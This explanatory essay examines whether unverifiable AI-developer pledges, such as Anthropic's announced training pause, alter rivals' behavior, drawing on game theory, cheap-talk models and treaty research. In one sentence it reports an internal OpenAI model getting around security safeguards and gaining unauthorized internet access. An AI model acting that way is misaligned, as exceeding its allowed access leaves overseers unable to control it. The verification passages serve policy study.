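# When unverifiable commitments between AI developers still change behavior

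## What is a commitment that no one can check?

An unverifiable commitment is a promise about conduct that outsiders cannot reliably observe with the means they have. AI companies make many of these commitments to each other, to governments and to the public. For example, they promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before using it, to guard it against theft, or to wait before building the next one. Governments have made such promises for much longer, mostly about weapons. Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether these promises change what the parties expect of each other and what they spend.

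On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, would not begin before January. Amodei (2026) presented this and several other steps as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says the delay will last at least six weeks, which he calls very substantial in a race where the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". StanislavKrym (2026) reposted this passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

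A rival has little way to tell whether Anthropic is doing as Amodei said. It can see the models Anthropic releases but not what runs on Anthropic's chips, and chips that could pretrain a new model can also answer customers' questions or run experiments. If engineers quietly started the run in December, the first outward sign might be a product launch months later. According to Lotz, Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research on its successors. Rivals would find that even harder to observe. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access much like an employee's, who might notice a run that had started early.

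### Promises, checks and penalties

A commitment, or pledge, is a stated promise about one's own future conduct, made to rivals, a government or the public. It is more than a description of current intentions. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies have promised, urges them to separate explanations of their plans from binding commitments. In practice the two overlap. Amodei's announcement was partly news, since Anthropic had already decided to wait and November was nearly over, and partly a promise about the weeks ahead.

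Verification is any means by which others can find out whether someone is keeping a promise, including inspectors, satellites, spies and employees who talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification for AI into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a company or state has declared was used as claimed, and they must rule out undeclared computing, whether in a known data center or a hidden one. A promise to hold back a training run depends heavily on the second task, because inspectors need evidence that the run did not happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out two ways to provide that evidence. The operator can prove that its chips are incapable of a large run, for instance because they sit in small groups with connections too slow for them to train one model together.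 Or it can account for so many of the hours its chips have worked that too few remain for a large run.

Enforcing a promise means penalizing a breach, which is separate from detecting one. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that leaders of several AI companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. The accord provides for independent external auditors, but it is voluntary, and President Trump described it as "morally binding". Auditors could therefore find a breach without the company facing any penalty beyond embarrassment. A law that fined secret training runs but gave nobody the right to look for them would have a penalty but no means of detection. Since a breach normally has to be detected before it can be penalized, outsiders usually can't enforce a promise they can't check.

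### Unverified and unverifiable

Many promises have no agreed inspections but are still easy to monitor from a distance. These are unverified commitments. Two navies that agree to limit their battleships don't need to inspect each other's shipyards, because a battleship takes years to build and then has to go to sea, where others can see it. Similarly, seismometers in other countries record any sizeable underground nuclear test.

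Unlike a battleship, a flask of bacteria can't be detected from outside the building, and even an inspector standing next to it may have trouble telling vaccine research from weapons work. An AI model is more like the flask. It is a set of files on a company's servers, and the company can use it internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Promises about this kind of conduct are unverifiable, and the lack of inspectors is only part of the reason.

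Whether anyone can check a commitment depends on technology and access. In simulations, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a modest power meter at a data center could catch most training runs that an operator tried to hide. But the operator has to let someone install the meter. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programs and staff interviews could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, though how much assurance is unclear. They expect that states could get around checks built into chips, or attached to them, until researchers make substantial progress. So Anthropic's competitors cannot verify its promise in 2026, but they might be able to verify the same promise a few years later.

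### What AI companies promise

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have made many of their safety promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the frameworks as "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. The primer's main example is a model that could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Under the OpenAI framework of that time, the company could not release a model that still rated "high" for risk after protections, or further develop one that rated "critical". Anthropic required stricter security and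 safeguards at each higher level of capability. Google DeepMind decided case by case which protections to apply.

Anyone can read the framework and see when a model goes on sale. Outsiders mostly cannot see how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability, which matters because a model that seems harmless under one set of prompts may not be under another. They also cannot easily see how well the company protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. A single framework can therefore contain both verifiable and unverifiable promises, so it makes little sense to apply either label to the whole document.

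### Two games

The effect a promise can have depends on what the other side would want to do if it believed the promise. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models that lead to opposite conclusions about this effect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The name comes from a story about two suspects, held separately, who must each choose whether to confess (defect) or keep silent (cooperate). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states the condition as T > R > P > S. T is the temptation of defecting alone, R the reward for cooperating together, P the punishment when both defect, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Here is a version for two AI developers, with invented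 numbers. The first number in each cell goes to the developer and the second to its rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Developer trains | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the rival holds back, the developer gets 5 by training and 4 by holding back. If the rival trains, it gets 3 by training and 0 by holding back. Even if the rival promises to hold back and the developer believes it, the developer should still train, and it now expects to get 5 instead of 3.

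The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers to cooperate if confident enough that the other will. The payoffs below are the encyclopedia's, relabeled for developers. The only difference from the table above is that training while the rival holds back earns 3 instead of 5.

| | Rival holds back | Rival trains |
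|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer trains | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither developer can gain by changing course alone: both hold back, or both train. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back has an average payoff of 4p, while training always yields 3, so it should hold back if p is greater than three quarters. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts p at 50 percent, should train. If a promise raises that estimate to 80 percent, it should hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back averages 4p and training averages 3 + 2p, so training is the better choice at every probability.

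In a stag hunt, a promise can therefore work by reducing the listener's doubt that the other side will cooperate, provided the listener has some reason to believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise has to change the payoffs. Suppose a developer that broke its promise while its rival held back lost 2 points, because its reputation suffered or angry staff resigned. The 5 in the prisoner's dilemma table would drop to 3, and the game would become the stag hunt. But a company's reputation suffers only if people learn what it did, and they may not find out that it broke an unverifiable commitment.

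Outsiders can't easily tell which game AI companies are in. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That pressure fits both tables, since a developer that holds back alone gets 0 in each. The games differ in how a company would act if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. A company that would race ahead faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that would gladly stop too faces a stag hunt. Companies may also differ from each other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if just one of two players would defect regardless, and the other knows it, both end up defecting.

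### Three tests of a promise

For any pledge, one can ask whether its maker kept it, whether the maker would have acted the same way without it, and whether it changed rivals' expectations or spending. The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others.

Whether Anthropic keeps its word about its delay, for example, will depend on what it does before January. Amodei's stated reason for the delay is that Anthropic wanted better security and better alignment (a closer match between a model's behavior and what its developers intend) than it had at the time. If so, the announcement did not cause the decision to delay, which came first. The public date could still affect what Anthropic does later, if engineers grew impatient in December and managers felt unable to go back on it.

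According to Lotz, OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models, in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI acted before Anthropic, so it was not following Anthropic's lead. Its decision may have influenced Anthropic, or both companies may have been reacting to the same worrying developments. Showing that Anthropic's promise changed rivals' behavior would require evidence of their plans before and after it, such as budgets, hiring and launch dates.

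A promise that no one can check can change behavior even if its maker breaks it. A government could secretly break a promise while its rivals, believing it, cut their own programs. The promise would then have changed behavior a great deal, and for the worse. Or a company could keep its promise to stop while its competitors, who do not believe it, continue to race against it. Where no one can check, whether the maker kept its word may also remain unknown for years, until a defector, a leak or an archive reveals the answer.

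### The selection effect

Good conduct by those who signed a pledge is weak evidence that the pledge works, because they might have chosen the same conduct anyway (a selection effect). Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the school orchestras. She counts about as many wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, as at fifteen in a district without cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

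Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so high compliance may mean only that the treaty required little. Downs and colleagues therefore look at the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so researchers have to estimate it from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend before it, and Downs and colleagues concede that both methods are crude. By this standard, a company's pledge to run tests it already runs has no depth, even if the company complies perfectly.

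Comparing signers with non-signers does not solve the problem. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) gives the example of doctors who let sick and healthy people decide whether to take a new drug, then compare the health of those who took it with the health of those who didn't. Mostly the sick will have taken it, so the comparison confuses the effect of the drug with the effect of the disease. Real trials avoid this by assigning sick patients at random to the drug or a placebo, but nobody can assign treaties to states at random.

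Von Stein studied Article VIII of the treaty of the International Monetary Fund, in which states promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as trade. Among the countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent about four years before they signed. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons had estimated the effect of signing at up to 27 percentage points. After adjusting for unobserved motives that might lead a government both to sign and to comply, von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

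Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed this. They put von Stein's revised estimate at 13 percentage points and traced much of the drop to other changes in the statistical model. They also objected more generally that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. Only governments that expect to comply will sign, but signing stakes their reputation, so they will try harder than others to resist temptation. Governments may also behave well early to prepare for signing, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for that behavior. Simmons and Hopkins instead matched each signer with non-signers in similar circumstances and found an effect close to the original one. However, matching accounts only for the circumstances researchers include, and none include a government's sincerity.

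The ideal comparison is between two parties that are alike in everything, including their intentions, except that one made the promise. Where that isn't possible, the best evidence comes from cases where keeping a promise hurts its maker in a way it did not foresee, because its original plans no longer explain why it complies. Frontier developers are hard to compare because there are only a handful of them, they differ in many ways, and several of the largest signed the same White House accord, which leaves few non-signers to match them with. Laboratory experiments come much closer to the ideal because a researcher can randomly choose which players may exchange promises, although the players are rarely companies and the sums at stake are small.

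## When can words alone change what a rival does?

Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds no one and sending it does not itself change anyone's payoff, including the sender's. A promise that outsiders can't check comes close, because a developer loses little by making it or by secretly breaking it.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that unverifiable promises can matter, because people respond to words and their responses affect payoffs. They imagine an employer with two jobs to fill, one demanding and one easy, and an applicant who knows how able she is. If an able applicant would be bored in the easy job and a less able one would be miserable in the demanding one, neither has a reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask. But if the demanding job pays so well that every applicant wants it, the employer learns nothing by asking, because every applicant would claim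 to be able.

Two rival developers fall somewhere between these cases. Both may want to avoid an expensive race, which is a reason to be honest with each other, but each is also tempted to lie because it benefits when the other slows down. How much a pledge can achieve depends on the relative strength of these motives, so it helps to put numbers on them.

### A race in three numbers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race or hold back without seeing the other's decision. If both hold back, each gets 0. Racing lowers a developer's payoff by c, which might include chips, salaries and safety work left undone. If only one races, it also gains m, the value of being ahead, and the other loses d, the damage from falling behind. With c = 4, m = 2 and d = 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the developer's listed before its rival's.

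| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| Developer races | −2, −10 | −4, −4 |

This is a stag hunt. To find out how confident a developer must be before it holds back, let p be the probability it gives to the rival's holding back. If it races, it pays c for certain and collects m with probability p, so it expects pm − c. If it holds back, it expects −(1 − p)d. Holding back is at least as good when

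−(1 − p)d ≥ pm − c, or p ≥ (d − c)/(d − m),

provided that d is larger than m. With these numbers the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. A developer that puts p at 0.6 expects −4 from holding back and −2.8 from racing, so it races. If its rival reasons the same way, both end up with −4 when they could have had 0. Fear of falling behind makes the threshold higher. If d were 20 instead of 10, each developer would need to be 89 percent sure of the other.

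*Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that weighed building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum recommended building. It did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, which a pledge would have raised as an option.

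### How a pledge moves a belief

The developer described earlier, which puts p at 0.6, expects 60 out of 100 rivals in this position to hold back and 40 to race. If all 60 that mean to hold back pledge to do so before the developer decides, and 20 of the 40 that mean to race falsely pledge the same, the developer hears 80 pledges, of which 60 are sincere. A rival that pledges will therefore hold back with probability 60/80, or 0.75, which is just high enough for the developer to hold back too.

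If all 40 would-be racers pledge falsely, 60 of the 100 pledges the developer hears are sincere, so its belief stays at 0.6. It races, as it would have if nobody had pledged.

In the version where half of the racers lie, the other 20 make no pledge, so a developer that hears no pledge knows that its rival will race. A pledge can therefore reassure people only if its absence would have alarmed them. This is a problem for promises that everyone makes. If a company that planned to race would have signed the White House accord as readily as one that didn't, the signatures should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether a signatory would race.

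### Worth keeping and worth believing

How many would-be racers lie depends on what they gain by lying. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for a promise. It is self-committing if its maker would want to keep it once others believed it. It is self-signaling if its maker would want others to believe it only when planning to keep it. Suppose Susan wants to have dinner with Roberto and tells him which restaurant she is going to. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want to send him to the wrong place. Her message passes both tests, so Roberto can safely believe it.

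The developer's pledge is self-committing, because if the rival believes it and holds back, the developer gets 0 by keeping its word and −2 by breaking it. The pledge isn't self-signaling, because a developer that has secretly decided to race also wants its rival to hold back. It gets −2 if the rival does and −4 if the rival races, so lying gains it m, which is 2 here. If lying also carries no penalty, every developer that plans to race will make the pledge, and the rival's belief will stay at 0.6.

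Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, argued against the idea that players can reach the better outcome of a stag hunt by talking. He concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this argument has force but suspect that talking would help the hunters cooperate considerably.

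The disagreement is partly about why anyone would lie. In a stag hunt, a player races only out of fear that the other will. A developer that expects its rival to believe its pledge has no such fear, so it would rather keep the pledge than break it. The liar in Aumann's story must have decided to race for some other reason, or must doubt that its pledge will persuade the rival but make it anyway. Charness considers both views internally consistent, since each depends on what the players expect of each other, and he tested them in the laboratory. He also quotes an earlier remark by Farrell that Aumann's criticism is compelling if players choose their move before they speak, but that matters are less clear if they speak first. Anthropic had decided to delay its training run before Amodei announced it, so a skeptical competitor could ask what Amodei would have said if it had decided not to delay.

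A small change in the payoffs can remove the motive for lying. *Coordination in games with incomplete information* (McDaniel 2011) compares two stag hunts in which firms decide whether to enter a market. In both, each firm gets 4 if neither enters and 2 if both do, and a firm that stays out alone gets 0. In the first version, a firm that enters alone gets 3, so even a firm that plans to enter wants its rival to stay out. In the second, it gets only 1, so a firm that plans to enter wants its rival to enter too, and a promise to stay out is self-signaling. For AI developers, the second version would mean that m was negative. That could happen if, say, a company racing alone drew all of the regulators' attention, but being ahead is usually an advantage.

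Even honest messages can be ignored. If a listener ignores everything a speaker says, the speaker may as well say anything, and the listener is right to ignore a speaker who would say anything. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Heller and Kuzmics (2020) write in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* that communication alone only adds equilibria, and the ones that existed without it survive. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. People normally start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Still, theory of this kind can show only that a pledge may work.

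Companies have coordinated with surprisingly little communication. Heller and Kuzmics mention a series of 1997 US radio spectrum auctions in which bidders colluded by using the last digits of their bids to tell each other which regions they wanted. Those firms mainly had to settle who got what. Farrell and Rabin discuss a harder case, in which one of two competitors proposes that both cut their output. The proposal isn't self-signaling, since a firm gains if its rival cuts output while it does not. They note that antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from discussing prices, and that experiments generally support the law.

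### When racing alone pays

The analysis so far assumed that m is smaller than c. If m is 6 instead of 2, a developer that races while its rival holds back gets 6 − 4 = 2, which is better than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold formula now gives (10 − 4)/(10 − 6) = 1.5. Since no probability can exceed 1, a developer does better by racing however confident it is that its rival will hold back.

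In that case, a promise to hold back fails both tests. The developer making it would want to break it precisely when its rival believed it, and a developer planning to race would gladly make the same promise.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has a more elaborate example, in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. In every round, unsafe development earns more whatever the other company does. A risk that grows with each unsafe choice holds the companies back, because it can wipe out everything a company has earned, including the prize for winning. That risk belongs in c, so two companies with the same technology could be in different games because one takes the danger to itself more seriously. Their position in the race may matter too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development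 became attractive to players who had fallen behind, as a chance to catch up.

### How fear spreads

So a developer would like to know its rival's c but usually can't. This uncertainty can cause a race even when almost nobody wants one. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) uses the same payoffs for two governments that must decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. The cost includes leaders' preferences as well as money, since some leaders enjoy the prestige of new weapons and others would rather spend on fighting poverty. A government whose cost is below m, a committed arms-builder, arms whatever it expects the other to do. Every other government would rather that neither side armed.

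If q is the probability that the other side will arm, a government arms when its cost is below m + q(d − m). Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, with m = 2 and d = 10 as before. The reasoning then runs like this:

1. Governments with costs below 2 are committed arms-builders. They make up a quarter of the total, so every government must put q at 0.25 or more.
2. At q = 0.25, any government with a cost below 4 arms. That is half of them.
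3. At q = 0.5, any government with a cost below 6 arms, which is three quarters.
4. At q = 0.75, any government with a cost below 8 arms, which is all of them.

Each government can work through these steps in advance, see that the other will do the same, and start building before any of them happen.

The result holds even when far fewer than a quarter of governments are committed to building arms. If m is 0.08, only 1 percent are committed. The share that arms then grows from 1 percent to 2.2 percent, then to 3.8 percent, and reaches everyone at the fifteenth step. Any starting share above zero eventually leads everyone to arm. The governments in the middle would gladly have lived in peace, and each knows that the other probably would too.

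This requires what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. F(c) × d must be at least c at every cost level, where F(c) is the share of governments with costs below c. If a government expects all those with lower costs to arm, that fear must be enough to make it arm too, whatever its own cost. The condition fails if the governments know each other's costs fairly well, because then hardly any have costs far enough below the typical level to prompt the next ones to arm. The fear also cannot spread if everyone knows even one side's cost.

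It also stops if some governments find arming so expensive that they would rather fall behind. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) gives a formula for this case. If the highest cost is 12 instead of 8, with m still at 0.08, only about 4 percent of governments arm. A few parties that are certain never to race can thus make many others less likely to race, even if they have never met.

### How messages can stop it

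Each government now announces either "Hawk" or "Dove" before it decides whether to arm. The announcements don't directly affect payoffs, and nobody can check them. An arrangement in which tough governments say Hawk and gentle ones say Dove is unstable, because a government that hears Hawk will arm in self-defense, so tough governments would rather say Dove. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arrangement of this kind always ends in an arms race.

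The arrangement that works divides governments into three groups by their costs. Very tough governments, which have the lowest costs and include all the committed arms-builders, say Dove but arm anyway. Fairly tough governments, whose costs are a little higher, say Hawk. Peaceable governments, whose costs are higher still, say Dove and hold back if the other side also says Dove. If both sides say Hawk, neither arms. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both arm.

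Two governments that both say Hawk can leave each other alone because a committed arms-builder says Dove, to lull its rival. A fairly tough government that hears Hawk can therefore infer that the other side would be content with peace. Saying Hawk also helps the peaceable governments. Without these messages, fear spreads from each group to the one with slightly higher arming costs, and it reaches the peaceable through the fairly tough. Once the fairly tough have identified themselves, a peaceable government that hears Dove knows its rival is either peaceable or very tough, with a gap in costs between the two. If the very tough are rare enough, their presence doesn't frighten the peaceable into arming.

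An example shows why a government might send the less reassuring message. Costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 8, with d = 10 and m = 0.08. Under Baliga and Sjöström's equations, about 14 percent of governments are then very tough, 6 percent fairly tough and 80 percent peaceable. A government with a cost of 1.3 is fairly tough and has three sensible options.

- It can say Dove and trust a rival that says Dove. The 14 percent who are lying will then cost it 10 each time, and its average loss is 1.47.
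- It can say Dove and arm. It pays 1.3 for certain and takes advantage of the 80 percent who trust it, but that is worth only 0.08 each time. Its average loss is 1.24.
- It can say Hawk. It still has to arm against nearly everyone, but when it meets another Hawk it saves the whole 1.3. Its average loss is just under 1.23.

Saying Hawk is better by about a hundredth of a point. A government with a cost of 0.5 would save too little from meeting another Hawk, so it prefers to lie. A government with a cost of 4 would lose 3.8 on average by saying Hawk but only 1.6 by saying Dove and trusting, so it accepts the risk of meeting a liar.

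According to the theorem, the probability of an arms race falls toward zero as committed arms-builders become rarer, but the theorem doesn't specify how rare they must be. For different values of m, the chance that both sides hold back in this example is as follows.

| Share of committed arms-builders | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 65% |
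| 1 in 20 | 0% | 44% |
| 1 in 4 | 0% | The arrangement breaks down |

If even 1 percent of governments are committed to building arms, there is a one-in-three chance that somebody arms, mostly because other governments imitate the committed ones. Once the share passes about 7.5 percent, the equations have no solution. These figures depend on the assumed costs, but they suggest that a chance of arming "close to zero" requires a very trustworthy population.

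The result also requires that both sides speak as well as act, that their costs be unrelated, and that they agree about the size of m and d. They must also expect each other to follow this arrangement, though other equilibria exist. One is babbling, and another produces peace only about half the time even when committed arms-builders are very rare. Some peaceable governments will also trust a liar and lose d. Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable in any equilibrium that ever produces peace, because a committed arms-builder will never admit to being one. On average, every type of government still does better than it would if an arms race were certain.

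Historical examples illustrate the three groups. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval accord that he did not intend to respect, the strategy of a very tough government posing as a dove. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. These cases show that leaders have used such tactics, but not that the model explains the outcomes.

### What the parties are unsure about

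In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments are unsure about each other, but they might instead be unsure about the world. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two governments that are unsure whether military technology favors attack. If it does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it doesn't, they are in a stag hunt. Each gets its own estimate, which may be slightly off.

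A government's estimate may be favorable enough to make it certain that it is in a stag hunt, and certain that its rival is certain too. But it may still be unsure whether the rival is certain that the government is certain, and so on. Acharya and Ramsay show that such doubts, however remote, are enough to make both governments defect every time. With the threshold of 0.75 from the worked example, each further layer of certainty requires an estimate that is better by half the margin of error, so no estimate is good enough to satisfy the endless layers.

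Talking often fails to help here. If only one government can speak, no finite list of messages makes any difference, and the payoffs in the worked example meet the conditions for this result. If both can speak and each has two messages, cooperation still has no chance, provided that racing alone is nearly as good as mutual restraint. In the worked example the difference between the two is 2, and the result requires it to be below about 0.86, so the two-speaker case remains open there. Acharya and Ramsay aren't sure how far the two-speaker result extends. They trace the contrast with Baliga and Sjöström to the speakers' motives. Governments with different private costs care to different degrees about deceiving and about coordinating, so they choose different messages, but governments that differ only in their estimates of the same fact don't vary in this way.

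AI developers probably have both kinds of doubt. They don't know each other's budgets or scruples, and they don't know whether a lead of a few months would be worth a fortune or almost nothing. To the extent that the second doubt drives their decisions, Amodei's announcement looks weak, because it came from only one company. Evidence about the value of a lead might do more if every company could see it and knew the others had seen it. Baliga and Sjöström note that in models related to Acharya and Ramsay's, a sufficiently precise public signal can make cooperation possible again.

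Outsiders can use words to push rivals toward arming. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who knows one leader's costs and is known to want that leader to be aggressive. The extremist makes a provocative statement only when the leader is wavering. The statement makes the rival more likely to arm, and the leader then arms out of fear. Ignoring the provocation doesn't help a leader who expects the other side to react to it. The extremist's silence is harmful too, because the rival can infer from it that the leader may already be aggressive enough without provocation. Both leaders would be better off without the extremist, whatever their costs.

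### When restraint invites racing

In these examples d was larger than m, so a developer became more willing to hold back as it grew more confident that its rival would. If m is larger than d, confidence has the opposite effect. Suppose c is still 4, but being ahead is worth 6 and falling behind means losing only 2. Against a rival that races, the developer loses 2 by holding back and 4 by racing, so it holds back. Against a rival that holds back, it gains 2 by racing and gets 0 by holding back, so it races. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses.

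The developer's expected gain from racing instead of holding back is now 4p − 2, where p is the probability it assigns to its rival holding back, so it races if p is above one half. Suppose p is 0.4. The developer holds back because it is too worried about a collision. If the rival then makes an unverifiable pledge to hold back, and the developer believes it enough to raise p to 0.6, the developer races, which is what the pledge was meant to prevent.

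Such a pledge would be easy to believe, because a developer that planned to race would rather look determined and frighten the rival off. Even a developer that planned to hold back wouldn't want this rival to believe the pledge. But companies also make promises to employees, governments and the public, and they can't stop competitors from hearing them.

The effect of a fully believed pledge therefore depends on how the listener's cost of racing compares with its m and d. The names in the table come from Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*.

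| Listener's payoffs | Type | Response to a believed pledge |
|---|---|---|
| c between m and d, with d larger | Coordination type | Holds back because of the pledge |
| c below both | Dominant strategy hawk | Races, as it would have anyway |
| c above both | Dominant strategy dove | Holds back, as it would have anyway |
| c between d and m, with m larger | Opportunistic type | Races because of the pledge |

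Historians and strategists have long argued over which of these describes real rivals. Baliga quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye's textbook contrast between the First World War, as an unwanted spiral of hostility, and the Second, as a failure to deter Hitler. Aumann argued in his Nobel lecture that during the Cold War "disarming would have led to war".

People who sincerely want restraint can embolden the other side. Baliga and Sjöström analyze a pacifist who knows the inclinations of a country's leader and can hold a peace rally. In a game of chicken, the pacifist holds the rally only when the leader is a moderate who would otherwise have been aggressive. The rival sees the rally and becomes more aggressive, and the leader, expecting this, backs down. The pacifist gets the restraint it wanted from its own side and the rival benefits, but the leader would have banned the rally if possible.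 The chance that both sides hold back can fall, depending on the model's parameters.

For AI, much depends on how easily a company that falls behind can recover. If it can copy the leader's methods within a few months, d is small, and a competitor's pause may look like a chance to get ahead. If the leader can use its models to build better ones and pull further away, d is very large, and companies may race mainly because they fear each other. Rivals may disagree about how easy it is to recover, so a single public pledge could persuade one to slow down and another to speed up.

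## What do models of an AI race say about voluntary pledges?

The games described so far have two players who each move once. But AI guidelines are addressed to hundreds of laboratories, and a race can last for years, so several researchers have built models with more players or longer races.

### Guidelines that spread by imitation

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models when researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. An earlier survey had counted at least 84 such guidelines. The model has 100 researchers in groups of equal size, which could represent laboratories or university departments. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1 and either follows a guideline, at a cost of c, or ignores it. If too few members of a group follow it, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses a fraction m of their endowment.

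| | Enough of the group follows | Too few follow |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher follows | 1 − c | 1 − rm − c |
| Researcher ignores | 1 | 1 − rm |

Within any group, those who ignore the guideline end up c better off than those who follow it. Following it benefits a member only if that brings the group up to the threshold. Since r and m matter only as a product, a 10 percent chance of losing everything affects behavior as much as a certain loss of 10 percent. Both represent researchers' beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong.

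Researchers in the model choose strategies by imitation rather than calculation. One picked at random looks at another and may copy the other's strategy. The chance of copying is 51 percent if the other strategy's average payoff is 0.01 higher, and 92 percent if it is 0.5 higher. Researchers therefore sometimes copy a worse strategy, and they occasionally switch at random. This randomness can move the population between stable states. There are often two, one in which almost everyone ignores the guideline and one in which followers and ignorers coexist, so LaCroix and Mohseni measured how much time the population spends near each.

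Group size had a surprisingly large effect. LaCroix and Mohseni compared groups of 2, 5, 10 and 20, in which following a guideline cost 1 percent of a researcher's endowment and at least half the group had to follow for it to succeed. Smaller groups favored cooperation. Suppose that failure costs half the endowment on average. In a pair, one follower is enough, so a researcher gains by following unless the partner is at least 98 percent likely to follow anyway. In a group of 20, a researcher makes a difference only if exactly 9 of the other 19 follow. If 10 percent of all researchers follow the guideline, the chance of that is about 3 in 100,000. Researchers don't gain by following until about a quarter of them already do, so a guideline with few early supporters tends to die out despite its low cost.

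Developers are also more likely to cooperate when cooperating requires less of them and when they perceive greater danger. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend modest guidelines on single issues, offered to small groups that can choose whether to join.

The model can't show whether an unverifiable promise changes anything, because in it, researchers who say they will cooperate always do. It is about who would sign. The small number of frontier developers seems to help, since each has a fair chance of deciding the outcome. But small groups succeed in the model partly because there are many of them, and researchers in failing groups can copy those in successful ones. The frontier developers are a single group with no others to copy. A failure in the model also hurts only the group that failed, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

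### A race with pledges and punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can lie. Two developers compete for a prize of 10,000, which takes about 100 rounds to reach at the safe speed of 1. An unsafe developer moves at speed s, which is 1.5 in the main example. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who tie split it, but an unsafe winner may lose everything. If the probability of that loss is 60 percent, a developer's payoffs per round are roughly as follows, leaving out small running costs and income.

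| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

The developers face a prisoner's dilemma. If both are safe, they split a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, so each earns 50 per round. An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per round. It has only a 40 percent chance of keeping the prize, so its expected payoff is 60 per round.

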